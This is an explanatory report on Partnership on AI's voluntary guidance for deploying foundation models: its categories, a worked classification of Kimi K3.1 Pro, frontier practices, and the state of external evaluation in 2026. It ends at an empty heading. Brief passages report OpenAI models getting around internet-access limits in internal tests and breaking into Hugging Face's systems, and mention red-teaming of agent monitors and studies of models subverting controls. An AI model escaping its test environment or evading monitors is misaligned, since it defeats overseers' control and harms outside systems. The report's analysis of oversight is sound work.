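# Partnership on AI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment

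## What is the guidance, and who wrote it?

The *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* is a set of voluntary safety practices for organisations that train large AI models. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations, released the first version in October 2023 and expanded it in 2024. The 22 guidelines cover a model's life from early research to retirement. A developer finds the ones that apply by stating how capable its model is and how it plans to release it. For most guidelines, PAI lists both baseline practices, which are the minimum it suggests, and recommended practices that go further.

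Companies do not have to follow the guidance, which Partnership on AI (2023) launched as guidelines "for voluntary action", with no penalty for ignoring them. On the website that hosts the text, *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI also says that the guidance is not meant to replace regulation or to provide complete instructions for implementation.

AI researchers from Apple, Amazon, Google and DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft set up PAI in late 2016, and six directors from non-profit organisations joined the board in 2017, according to Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors. Under the rules in Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, companies cannot tie their main contributions to a particular project, and directors do not decide what a project concludes. Partnership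 on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) gives the latest breakdown of revenue, with 53% from companies and 47% from philanthropy. PAI now has 142 partners and describes itself as neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation.

### Models, weights and tests

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that others can adapt or build on for many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The definition in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), a checklist for frontier models, mentions two common ways to adapt one, prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means giving the model written instructions without changing it. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further, usually on a much smaller and more specific dataset.

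Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, so a great deal depends on whether the developer releases them.

Many developers do not. They offer access through an API (application programming interface), where a customer's software sends a request to the developer's computers and gets the model's answer back. The weights stay put. The developer can check who its customers are, limit how many requests they send, filter the answers and cut off anyone who misuses the service. Other developers publish the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model out of the developer's sight, and can fine-tune it to undo the safety training. PAI notes that after such a release the original developers cannot in practice decommission the systems that others build with the weights.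 The difficulty has not gone away since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found misuse harder to prevent and to trace with open-weight models, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* relates. (IISD is the International Institute for Sustainable Development.)

Many of the 22 guidelines rely on two kinds of test. In a model evaluation, testers give a model a planned set of tasks and record how it does. For frontier models, PAI wants these evaluations to cover fairness, harmful outputs, novel risks, interpretability (whether people can understand how the model arrives at its outputs) and unintended uses that the developer could foresee. In red teaming, people attack the model to find out how it fails. For example, an evaluation might ask every version of a model the same 500 chemistry questions, while a red teamer might spend an afternoon trying different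 wordings to get one dangerous recipe. PAI asks developers of frontier models to use outside red teamers who have a reason to find flaws, including both domain experts and people the model affects.

### From "Shared Protocols" to guidance

PAI had already published a white paper in 2021 with six recommendations for anticipating harm when researchers publish AI work, and Meta cited it when releasing its language model OPT-175B, according to Partnership on AI's *Safety Critical AI*. The guidance came out of the same programme as the white paper.

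In December 2022 PAI formed a Safety Critical AI Steering Committee. Its members came from the American Civil Liberties Union, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, and research institutes in Canada, the US and the UK. The date is slightly uncertain, since PAI wrote in April 2023 that the committee had already been meeting for six months.

That April announcement, Partnership on AI's *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*, explained why PAI chose to start with deployment. The way a developer releases a model influences how far it spreads and what harm follows, and before release the developer has several chances to test the model, add protections or stop altogether. PAI also thought voluntary norms were worth considering because nobody yet knew the technology's full downstream effects. This argument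 is weaker than it looks, because not knowing the effects is a reason to avoid writing detailed law too early but also a reason for binding precautions, which PAI did not address.

IBM hosted the opening workshop, titled "Protocols for Responsible Innovation of Large-scale Models", on 11 and 12 April 2023. By July the project had the working title "Shared Protocols". That summer, Partnership on AI (PAI) published a call to developers, *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, in which it promised a classification of risks, with ways to disclose, measure and reduce them that would vary by type of model, capability and release. PAI welcomed the voluntary commitments the White House had just secured from AI companies, and argued that turning such commitments into guardrails with some accountability would require input from others besides the companies.

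A working group started in July and met through the summer. Madhulika Srikumar, PAI's lead for AI safety, ran the drafting. By October PAI had replaced "protocols" in the title with the milder "guidance", though the plan from July was mostly unchanged.

PAI published the text in London on 24 October 2023, at its first Policy Forum. The forum was part of the AI Fringe, a series of independent events around the UK government's AI Safety Summit, which opened at Bletchley Park eight days later. The timing was deliberate. The headline of the press release presented the guidance as a way to inform AI governance ahead of the summit. Rebecca Finlay, PAI's chief executive, later chaired a roundtable at the summit on what national policymakers should do, and invited comments on the guidance in her account of the event, Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*. The comment period ran until 15 January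 2024. PAI expected to release a revised version that spring, but the first new material came in July.

### Who took part

According to PAI's website, more than 40 institutions were involved. Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) gives the number as "50+ organizations" but also, on the same page, as "50+ experts and model providers", so the first figure may count individual people as organisations.

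PAI names all fifteen members of the working group. Eight, a narrow majority, worked for technology companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five came from research and policy bodies: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and The Future Society. The other two were PAI staff.

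PAI's partner lists are a poor guide to who worked on the guidance. Anthropic had people on both the steering committee and the working group, but it is missing from the partner lists in the annual reports for 2023 and 2025. The 2023 list has 19 industry, 26 academic and 74 civil society partners, with OpenAI in the civil society group.

None of these organisations signed the text, and PAI says not to read the guidance "as representing views from the individual contributors or organizations". An OpenAI employee helped write it, for example, but that did not commit OpenAI to doing anything in it. By contrast, 18 organisations had signed on by the end of 2023 to use PAI's earlier framework for synthetic media (AI-generated images, sound and video). For the model guidance, the annual report lists "10+ endorsements". The press release included eight messages of support, all from people with a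 seat on PAI's board, its steering committee or the working group. One of them, Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, praised the effort but insisted that updated regulation was urgently needed for harms that automated systems were already causing.

PAI's rule that directors do not decide the outcome of projects gave the drafting some protection from company influence. But Jerremy Holland of Apple, one of the fifteen people in the working group, was also chair of PAI's board by the time of the launch. Although nothing suggests that Holland dictated the text, the board and the drafting were less separate in practice than the rule implies.

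The digital rights group Access Now made a broader complaint when it resigned from PAI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. It wrote that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had seen no sign of PAI changing its member companies' attitudes. It added that members disagreed too much for PAI's publications to be useful to a group that wanted outright bans on some technologies, such as facial recognition. Access Now wrote this three years before the guidance came out, and its position left little room for compromise. The ACLU, another rights group, took part in the later work and supported the result. Still, Access Now's point about the lack of consensus also applies to the guidance. PAI concedes in several places that agreement had not been reached, noting, for example, that baseline practices for reporting safety incidents "are still emerging across stakeholders".

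### The risks on the map

The October 2023 edition of *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* includes a map of sixteen risks, which Partnership on AI (PAI) arranged along two lines.

The guidance distinguishes model risk from application risk. Model risk lies in the foundation model itself, such as biases in the training data or weaknesses that an attacker can exploit with specially crafted inputs. Application risk arises later, when others build the model into products or use it. PAI's examples of application risk are harm from incorrect or biased outputs, and malicious use.

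The guidance lists bias as both a model risk and an application risk, which is probably right. A developer can work on skewed data before release, but whether the skew keeps someone from getting a job or a loan depends on what another company builds. PAI defines model risks partly as those that model providers can address, so the distinction depends as much on who can act as on where a fault lies. The guidance covers some application risks, but only through steps a provider can take, such as writing documentation for developers who use its model or labelling synthetic media.

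The other line separates known from speculative risks. Known risks are those that people have identified and understand reasonably well from evidence or past experience. Hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact, and toxic language both fit that definition, as chatbot users had often encountered them by 2023. Speculative risks are uncertain or hypothetical, or have not yet been repeatedly observed or thoroughly studied. In its 2024 checklist, PAI names persuasion as one. Help with making biological weapons, also on the map, was arguably speculative when PAI drew up the map. A risk can change category as evidence comes in, and PAI expected the map to need revision.

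The map covers an unusually wide range of risks, from cyberattacks and bioweapons to environmental impacts and the treatment of data enrichment workers, the people who label training data and check model outputs. Srikumar presented this range as a way to bridge the different outlooks on risk in "the AI scientific and ethics communities". It is also why the guidelines list a practice on scanning for dangerous capabilities alongside one on paying data workers more than the local living wage.

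### Why model providers came first

PAI addressed the 2023 text to model providers, its term for organisations that train foundation models others may build on. PAI's table of the field also lists suppliers of chips, cloud computing and data, developers who build applications, consumers who use those applications, and people affected by them. In PAI's medical example, the doctor is the consumer and the patient is the affected user.

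PAI gave three reasons for starting with model providers. They have an outsized effect on everyone else because they build the systems on which the rest depends. They also had neither regulation nor shared good practice to guide them. Finally, companies and civil society groups both wanted to develop shared norms. The first reason is the most important, since a flaw in a foundation model, or a fix for one, can pass into every product built on it. The third concerns what was feasible in 2023 and has little to do with where the danger lies. PAI also hoped that providers would share practices they had so far developed internally, which may help explain why so many of their employees were in the working group.

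PAI first addressed the guidance to model providers. A company that trains a general model cannot know whether a customer will use it in a game or a hospital, and the risks of the two differ enormously. From the start, PAI told providers that application developers would still need to evaluate the risks of their own uses, and it listed how to share responsibility along the value chain as future work. In 2024 it extended the guidance to the companies that host models, adapt them and build applications on them.

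## How does it sort models and releases?

A model provider fills in a short form on PAI's website to find out which guidelines apply. The provider picks one of three model types and one of four release types, then says whether the release is a significant update to an existing model. The website then displays the matching list. PAI wrote guidelines for eleven of the twelve combinations of model and release type. For the twelfth, a frontier model with open weights, it only advises starting with a more restricted release.

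Partnership on AI holds that a model's danger depends on both what the model can do and who can access it. The group did not want to judge risk by size or generality alone, so a small model trained on biological data can fall into a higher category than a much larger one that composes music.

### The three model types

PAI lists three or four questions for each model type, and a model belongs to that type if any answer is yes.

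The lowest type, Specialized Narrow Purpose, is for models with limited general abilities and less potential for harm. PAI asks whether the model has a narrow, well-defined domain or task, is less useful in other contexts, and carries a lower risk of misuse. PAI's only example is music generation.

The Advanced Narrow and General Purpose category covers most of what people called generative AI when PAI wrote the guidance. A model belongs here if it works across many contexts or handles several kinds of material, such as text and images. It also belongs here if it can produce text, sound or video that is hard to tell from the real thing, or if someone could misuse it for impersonation, disinformation or a chemical, biological or cyber attack. A single-purpose model can qualify through its realistic output or potential for misuse, which is why PAI's examples include voice impersonation tools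 and scientific models alongside chatbots.

The highest type, Paradigm-shifting or Frontier, is for general-purpose models that significantly advance on the current state of the art. PAI asks:

- whether the model enables significantly more advanced capabilities than the current state of the art
- whether its size or computing power greatly exceeds current standards and shows a breakthrough in training at scale
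- whether it shows evidence of "self-learning" beyond what current AI can do
- whether the provider lets it carry out commands or act directly in the real world, through interfaces or applications that the provider has released

PAI attaches no figures to any of these and does not explain what it means by self-learning.

A yes to one test question is enough to place a model in a type, so the types overlap. A voice-cloning model has a narrow task, which makes it Specialized, and produces realistic speech, which makes it Advanced. When a model does not fit one category, PAI's rule is to choose the type with higher capability. The rule is cautious, and a wrong guess leads to some unnecessary testing. Applied strictly, though, it leaves few models in the lowest type. A music generator whose songs pass for real recordings meets one of the tests for Advanced, even though PAI uses music generators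 as its example of Specialized models. PAI presumably expected providers to use some judgement. Its November 2024 checklist for open models describes the Advanced type but includes no test questions for it.

### The four release types

A release counts as Open Access if it includes at least the model weights. The provider may also publish the code or the training data. The release is still open if the provider charges for a licence or also offers the model through a cloud service. Under Restricted API and Hosted Access, people can use the model only through an API, platform or interface that the provider controls. In Closed Development, only the provider's staff and a few outside testers have access.

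Research Release fits less neatly because it depends more on a model's purpose and how finished it is than on who has access. A release qualifies if it is meant to show research results, such as a demo or a fine-tuned version of an existing model, if commercial use would first require significant extra work, or if the model is less capable and robust than commercial equivalents. PAI excludes small individual projects.

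If a university posts the weights of a rough prototype for anyone to download, the release meets the tests for both Open Access and Research Release. PAI has a rule for choosing between model types when more than one fits, but none for release types. If the prototype is an Advanced model, the university faces 19 guidelines under one release type and 10 under the other. PAI describes research releases as made "in a restricted manner", which suggests that a public download should not qualify. But its practices for them include publishing a research licence that prohibits harmful applications, which makes most sense when people receive a copy of the model. The gap is more serious for frontier models, because PAI advises against an initial open release but gives 13 guidelines to a provider that calls the same download a research release. The provider could use that label to avoid PAI's advice,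 which PAI probably did not intend.

The meaning of "closed" has also shifted. On the website, Closed Development is a confidential stage before any public availability. In November 2024, Partnership on AI summarised the closed category as internal deployments where a company builds a model directly into its products without releasing it publicly. A company whose public chatbot runs on a model it shares with nobody else could fit that summary, but it also fits the website's test for restricted access, since customers reach the model through an interface the company controls. For a frontier model, the category determines whether 8 or 22 guidelines apply. The full checklist for closed frontier models doesn't resolve the ambiguity because it contains the definition of restricted access, apparently by mistake.

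Many models pass through more than one release type. A developer may test a model internally, then sell access through an API and later publish the weights. PAI tells providers with a phased rollout to select their current stage and return to the form as their plans progress.

### When an update counts as a new release

The form's third step covers updates to a model that has already been released. An update is significant if it drastically improves the model's architecture, knowledge, modalities or capabilities, if it poses new risks that need evaluation, or if it meaningfully expands the model's possible uses, good or harmful. PAI's examples are adding video to a text-only model and connecting a model to live databases. The database example shows that an update can be significant even if the provider doesn't change the model's weights.

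After a significant update, PAI encourages the provider to go back through the guidelines for its model and release type, "as appropriate". It has no separate guidelines for updates. The provider decides which updates are significant, and PAI gives no rule for a series of small updates that together change a model a great deal. An update can also move a model into a higher type. For example, a provider that gives its chatbot the ability to run commands should start again from the first step, because the answer to one of the frontier questions is now yes.

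### Does the guidance grow with capability and availability?

In the 2023 edition, Partnership on AI claimed that the guidelines are more extensive for more capable models and more available release types, and illustrated this with a diagram. One way to test this claim is to count the guidelines on the website. The table below gives the number for each combination of model and release type, with release types ordered from least to most available. The number in parentheses is how many of those guidelines contain at least one baseline practice. The others contain only recommended practices.

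| Model type | Closed Development | Research Release | Restricted API and Hosted Access | Open Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized Narrow Purpose | 5 (3) | 8 (4) | 11 (10) | 10 (9) |
| Advanced Narrow and General Purpose | 5 (5) | 10 (8) | 19 (18) | 19 (18) |
| Paradigm-shifting or Frontier | 8 (8) | 13 (13) | 22 (22) | No list |

The claim about capability holds up well. For any given release type, a more capable model never gets a shorter list of guidelines. The lists are the same length only for Specialized and Advanced models in closed development, and even there the Advanced model's list is stricter, because scanning for new risks and checking security are merely recommended for the Specialized model but have baselines for the Advanced one. The number of guidelines with a baseline rises with each step up in capability wherever there are two lists to compare.

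For every model type, the number of guidelines rises with availability, as PAI described, from closed development to research release to API access. From API access to open weights, the number drops by one for Specialized models and stays the same for Advanced models, while Frontier models have no list of guidelines for open release. Open release therefore never has more guidelines than API access, although it is the most available type of release and the hardest to reverse.

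This is partly because a provider has less to do once it has given up control. PAI makes up for this slightly in the content of the lists. For example, the baseline for releasing an Advanced model's weights includes testing beforehand whether fine-tuning could remove its safety features, while the API list for the same type has no such test. So the numbers understate what PAI asks of open models, but not by enough to support the diagram's claim.

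A few items in the lists also look like editing slips. Giving outsiders enough information to audit the model and its data is a baseline practice for a Specialized model behind an API and for a frontier model, but it is only recommended for an Advanced model behind an API. It is hard to see why a music generator should face a higher minimum here than a general chatbot. In the website's list for closed frontier models, one of the eight headings is about security vulnerabilities, but the text under it is about pre-systems cards, which set out a developer's plans before research begins. The 2024 checklist has the right text.

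### What counts as frontier

Most of the frontier questions compare a model with whatever else exists at the time. The website's examples list GPT-4, Claude, ChatGPT, Bard and Llama as Advanced models, one type below frontier. These examples evidently date from 2023, since Google dropped the name Bard in early 2024. The only frontier example is "extremely large multimodal models", with no product named. PAI also wrote that the guidance covered models "from existing to frontier", which suggests that it thought frontier models were still to come.

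When PAI launched the guidance, it could not name a model that the longest list of practices applied to. This may have helped companies accept the guidance, because they could agree to demanding practices for future models without conceding that the models they were selling needed them.

With a relative definition, nobody has to revise a number every year as models improve. But it ties the strictest practices to being first, which is a poor guide to danger. If one company releases a model that can talk a novice through making a pathogen, and a rival releases an equally capable model three months later, only the first advances the state of the art, although the second is just as dangerous. PAI also does not say whether a frontier model stays in that category after others overtake it. Fixed capability thresholds, which some developers use in their own frameworks, avoid this particular problem.

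Scale has become a weaker sign of a frontier model too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, took no more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Many took considerably less. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on checking how much computing power developers use, in *backslashN's Shortform*. It is also a problem for PAI's question about scale, because a model that gets ahead through better training methods will be missed if judged by scale. Under the website's "any" rule, though, such a model could still qualify on its capabilities.

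Unlike the other questions, the one about acting in the real world makes no comparison with other models, and it has come to cover more models over time. In the 2024 checklists, PAI added the term "agentic AI" to it and described assistants that would "eventually" perform complex tasks across applications. Developers now routinely sell models that do this. Read literally, the question means that any chatbot that can send an email from its user's account counts as a frontier model, however weak the underlying model is.

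How much this matters depends on how many criteria a model has to meet. On the website, one is enough. In the November 2024 checklists for frontier models, PAI wrote that a model "could be considered" frontier if it meets "at least some" of them, which could mean one but more naturally means two or more. PAI does not say which wording takes precedence. In 2023 it promised to keep the categories current, but in July 2026 the website still had the old examples and rule.

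### A worked example: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a good test of what these differences mean in practice because it works as an agent and nearly matches the best closed models, though Moonshot has no obligation to follow the guidance.

In December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It scored 337, a level that a publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had first reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. By this measure Kimi K3.1 Pro does not advance the state of the art, so the answer to PAI's question about capability is no.

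That answer was less obvious in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that when Moonshot launched the model through its API, it came second on a different Artificial Analysis index, with 55 points to Claude Opus 5.5's 58. If it had scored 60, a provider would have had to decide whether a two-point lead was a "significant" advance, and PAI gives no margin. The choice of test also matters. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro or its predecessors trail on all of these measures. But the answer might change if PAI meant the state of the art among open models, because Kimi K3.1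 Pro held that position.

The model's size is probably not a breakthrough. It has about 3 trillion parameters (individual weights), which is enormous, but *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains that the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July.

Self-learning is harder to judge because PAI doesn't define it. Kimi's launch page describes an internal test in which the model worked on software that controls a simulated human body. At first the figure collapsed within seconds, but the model analysed its results and revised the software until the figure could walk for 11.2 seconds. That is learning from experiments in some sense, but the model improved another program rather than itself, so either answer is defensible.

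The answer to the question about acting in the world is clearly yes. Moonshot offers the model in Kimi Code and Kimi Work, and it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well coding agents carry out tasks on a command line.

This single yes makes Kimi K3.1 Pro a frontier model under the website's rule. Under the usual reading of "at least some", it is an Advanced model, unless self-learning also counts. The instruction to choose the higher type when in doubt favours frontier, but it is on the website and not in the checklists.

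The update step does not remove the uncertainty. The model scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, against 55.95% for Kimi K3, a gain that is solid but hardly drastic. But Franzen also listed software-security work among its strengths, and better security skills can help attackers as well as defenders. That probably makes it a significant update, in which case Moonshot would return to whichever list applied.

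The guidance for Moonshot's model differs greatly depending on whether it is classed as a frontier model or an Advanced one. When Moonshot opened access through its products and API on 23 October, 22 guidelines would have applied to it as a frontier model, or 19 as an Advanced one. When Moonshot released the weights twelve days later, 19 guidelines would still have applied to it as an Advanced model, but as a frontier model it would have had none, only advice against releasing the weights.

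Even the clear yes depends on Moonshot having released applications with the model, because PAI asks about actions through interfaces or applications that the provider has released. If Moonshot had published only the weights, without Kimi Code or Kimi Work, the answer would arguably have been no, although anyone who downloaded the weights could have built the same kind of agent.

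## What does it ask of a frontier model offered through an API?

Partnership on AI's list for providers that sell access to a frontier model through an API is its longest, and the only one with all 22 guidelines. It includes about 60 baseline practices, with 25 in the pre-deployment group and only six in the post-deployment group.

Three guidelines do not apply to an Advanced model offered through an API: responsible iteration, the pre-systems card and the disclosure of severe labour-market risks. PAI also rewrites some of the practices the two lists share. The table summarises all 22 guidelines.

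| Group | Guideline | Main baseline practices | Examples of recommended practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Novel risks | Run experiments and red teaming to find new dangers | Work with governments, other labs and academics |
| | Responsible iteration | Forecast capabilities, start small, test, release in limited settings, adapt | Document each round and seek feedback |
| | Security | Test for weaknesses that could let people steal or manipulate the model | Reward outsiders who find bugs |
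| | Pre-systems card | Write down plans for data, testing and safety before research begins | Write a safety case; show the card to independent experts |
| | Risk management | Set up bodies and processes that define when not to release a model | Publish information about them |
| Pre-deployment | Internal evaluation | Test for fairness, harmful outputs, novel risks and unintended uses | Help to standardise evaluations |
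| | External evaluation | Give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time | Develop audits for particular uses |
| | Red teaming | Use staff and independent outsiders, repeatedly | Help to improve the methods |
| | Public reporting | Publish a key ingredient list, test results, limitations and risks | Follow formats such as model cards |
| | Downstream documentation | Explain appropriate uses, limitations and safe practices to developers | Write checklists with developers and civil society |
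| | Safeguards | Check identities, limit request rates, filter content, enforce terms of use | Make sure that users understand the terms |
| Post-deployment | Monitoring | Watch for misuse and for risks from combining models | Study real-world effects with outside researchers |
| | Incident reporting | Open secure channels; notify regulators and partners of critical incidents | Share anonymised incident data |
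| | Decommissioning | Set criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a model | Keep monitoring retired models |
| | Transparency reporting | Join efforts to agree on reporting standards | Publish regular reports on usage and violations |
| Societal impact | Third-party inspection | Give outsiders enough information to audit the model and its data | None |
| | Labour sourcing | Pay data workers above the local living wage | Survey workers about their conditions |
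| | Human rights | Assess effects on human rights before release | Publish the risks found |
| | Feedback | Give developers and users a way to comment | Seek out people whom the model affects indirectly |
| | Environment | Measure and report energy use and emissions | Weigh these effects in development decisions |
| | Synthetic content | Provide visible and embedded labels | Develop ways to identify synthetic text and voice |
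| | Labour market | Set severity thresholds, assess risks, share findings | Work with worker organisations on mitigation |

### Planning before the model exists

Responsible iteration means building and releasing a model in small steps and testing it at each one. Before development, the provider forecasts the model's capabilities and likely effects. It starts development on a smaller scale, looks for risks through evaluations and red teaming, addresses the risks it finds and updates the forecast. It then deploys the model in "limited, experimental environments" to study the effects before considering a full release, and adapts its plans to what it has learned.

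Suppose a company expects its next model to find software flaws about as well as a junior security professional. It first trains a small version, which turns out to be that good already. The company raises its forecast for the full-size model and adds more security tests. When the model is ready, the company gives 50 vetted security firms access for two months before opening the API to everyone else. These figures are invented because PAI supplies none, so a provider decides for itself how small to start, how long a limited release should last and which findings should stop the next step.

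The method also assumes that small models are a good guide to large ones. If an ability appears only at full size, the early rounds won't reveal it, and the provider has to catch it in the limited release. PAI called responsible iteration "an emerging and less-explored guardrail" and said people still had to learn how effective it was.

Internal testing can itself do harm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal tests and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PAI's security guideline is mostly about people getting in to steal or manipulate a model. It has no practice for keeping a model from getting out of its test environment, which was a less obvious worry in 2023 than it is now.

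A provider writes the pre-systems card before research begins and updates it as the work goes on. It covers the planned approach to training data, the tests and safety evaluations, responsible AI practices and the development team. Its name comes from the system card, which many developers publish when they release a model.

PAI describes this guideline as a way to "disclose" plans, but the baseline only calls for sharing the card with a regulator where the law requires it. Showing it to independent experts is a recommended practice, and PAI never asks for publication. In a country with no such law, a provider could write the card, show it to no one outside the company and still meet the baseline. The card might still be useful, since staff could later see whether the company had dropped a test it once thought necessary. PAI also noted that baseline practices for this kind of disclosure were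 still emerging.

PAI also recommends a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for a stated step. Here the step is development, so the provider explains "why the model is safe enough to develop" before it has a finished model to test. Its evidence has to come from forecasts, earlier or smaller models, and the precautions it plans to take. PAI doesn't ask for a safety case for release, which could draw on tests of the model itself. The guidance covers the safety case in a single sentence, and doesn't define how much safety is enough or give anyone the power to reject the argument.

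### Testing by outsiders

For an Advanced model, PAI's baseline for external evaluation is to give outside researchers "controlled access" and consult independent auditors. For a frontier model, PAI adds that evaluators should get "sufficient model access, computational resources, and time to conduct effective evaluations prior to deployment".

A shortage of any of those three resources can limit what a test finds. An evaluator who can only test the model with its safety filters on may learn little about what it could do without them. With less computing power, evaluators can make fewer attempts at each task, so a model that succeeds one time in fifty may look incapable. Evaluators with little time can use basic prompting and red teaming to find obvious weaknesses, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They need longer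 to design tests, adapt them to the model and fix them when they break.

PAI does not specify a number of days, and in practice evaluators have often had only a few. Outside evaluators had one week with each of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic staff had helped write the guidance. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation drawn largely from developers' own system cards, lists eight days for the UK government's AI Security Institute with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Three days hardly seems sufficient for a model that can work as an agent, because a single test of such a model may take hours to run.

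Companies have reasons to keep evaluators' access short. Longer access can delay a release and takes more staff to oversee. The model may also change in the last weeks before release, in which case the evaluators will have tested a version that nobody uses. A provider could reduce this last problem by giving evaluators an early version for building their tests and the final one for running them.

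PAI says little about who controls the evaluation results. The provider keeps the documentation and includes the findings in its own public report, but it may leave out findings if sharing them "carries sufficient risk of harm". The guidance gives evaluators no stated right to publish the results themselves, and nothing to rely on if they think the company has played down a serious one.

### External evaluation in 2026

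In 2023 PAI attached a note to this guideline admitting that robust third-party auditing "remains an open challenge", and it repeated the note in its November 2024 checklist. By September 2026, most outside evaluation of frontier models still consisted of testing a version of the model through an API, as Charnock and colleagues found. Evaluators can learn a good deal about the model this way, but not much about how the company uses and supervises it.

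Some evaluators have since had much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. In March one METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. That investigation was more limited, because the evaluators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

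In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings. PAI's guidance also calls for independent auditors, but it includes none of these conditions.

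In October Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access, and METR will publish the results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped", meaning that it has agreed limits, but OpenAI accepted that Apollo may make those limits public.

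The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that pilots of limited scope fall short of the access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. That seems right on the evidence so far, although the pilots may grow. A larger problem is that companies still decide whether to invite evaluators and on what terms. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, conclude that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and they report that disputes over publishing findings have already begun. The best access in 2026 goes well beyond PAI's baseline, but many ordinary pre-release tests probably still give evaluators too little time to meet it.

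### The key ingredient list

PAI asks providers to publish a "key ingredient list" for each model. For a frontier model, the list can include the computing power used in training, the number of parameters, the architecture (the design of the network), the approach to training data and the model's documentation. Providers should also publish benchmark results, intended and foreseeable unintended uses, risks and limitations, and a description of the tests and any gaps in them.

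The provider may withhold ingredients where sharing them carries "sufficient risk of harm". There is a case for this exception, since exact details of how a company taught a model advanced virology could help someone else build a more dangerous one. But the provider judges what risk is sufficient, and PAI does not ask it to say that it has left something out. Readers of the list therefore could not know whether a detail had been withheld, or whether the reason was danger or embarrassment.

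In this one area PAI asks for less from a frontier model than from an Advanced one. For Advanced models, PAI makes no exception for harm, lists dataset documentation among the ingredients, and separately asks for details of architecture and training methods. The equivalent frontier practices leave out the dataset documentation and those details. PAI partly makes up for this in its guideline on third-party inspection, which says a frontier provider should give academics and civil society groups enough information about the model and its data to audit them.

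PAI's exceptions do not include commercial secrecy. Anthropic now cites it as a reason to withhold information, such as details about computing power and training, and offers evaluators deep access instead. PAI's ingredient list covers both items, but PAI wrote only that the list "can include" them. A provider that keeps them secret for business reasons may therefore still comply with the guidance as worded, though this hardly fits its intent.

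### Identity checks, rate limits and filters

As a baseline, PAI asks the provider to use the API to apply identity or eligibility checks, rate limits and content filters. The provider should also publish terms of use that ban harmful applications and explain how it will enforce those terms. It should keep testing whether these controls work, including against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

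These controls serve different purposes. An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. According to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on how to respond when a released model proves dangerous, filters are well suited to stopping the spread of dangerous biological or chemical designs, and rate limits can slow the production of misinformation.

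One of their scenarios shows how much a rate limit can matter. A company lets customers send more prompts per hour, and its users discover that AI agents built on the model, which used to stall after a few minutes, now run well. Start-ups sell the agents widely. Then journalists find that a political group has used them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. The model never changed, so a provider following PAI's steps might not have treated the higher limit as an update that required new tests.

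PAI's baseline for these safeguards is word for word the same as for an Advanced model. The only addition is a recommended practice of taking extra steps to make sure users read and understand the terms. PAI asks a frontier provider to plan and test more than the provider of an ordinary chatbot, but not to control its customers more tightly.

### Reporting incidents and withdrawing a model

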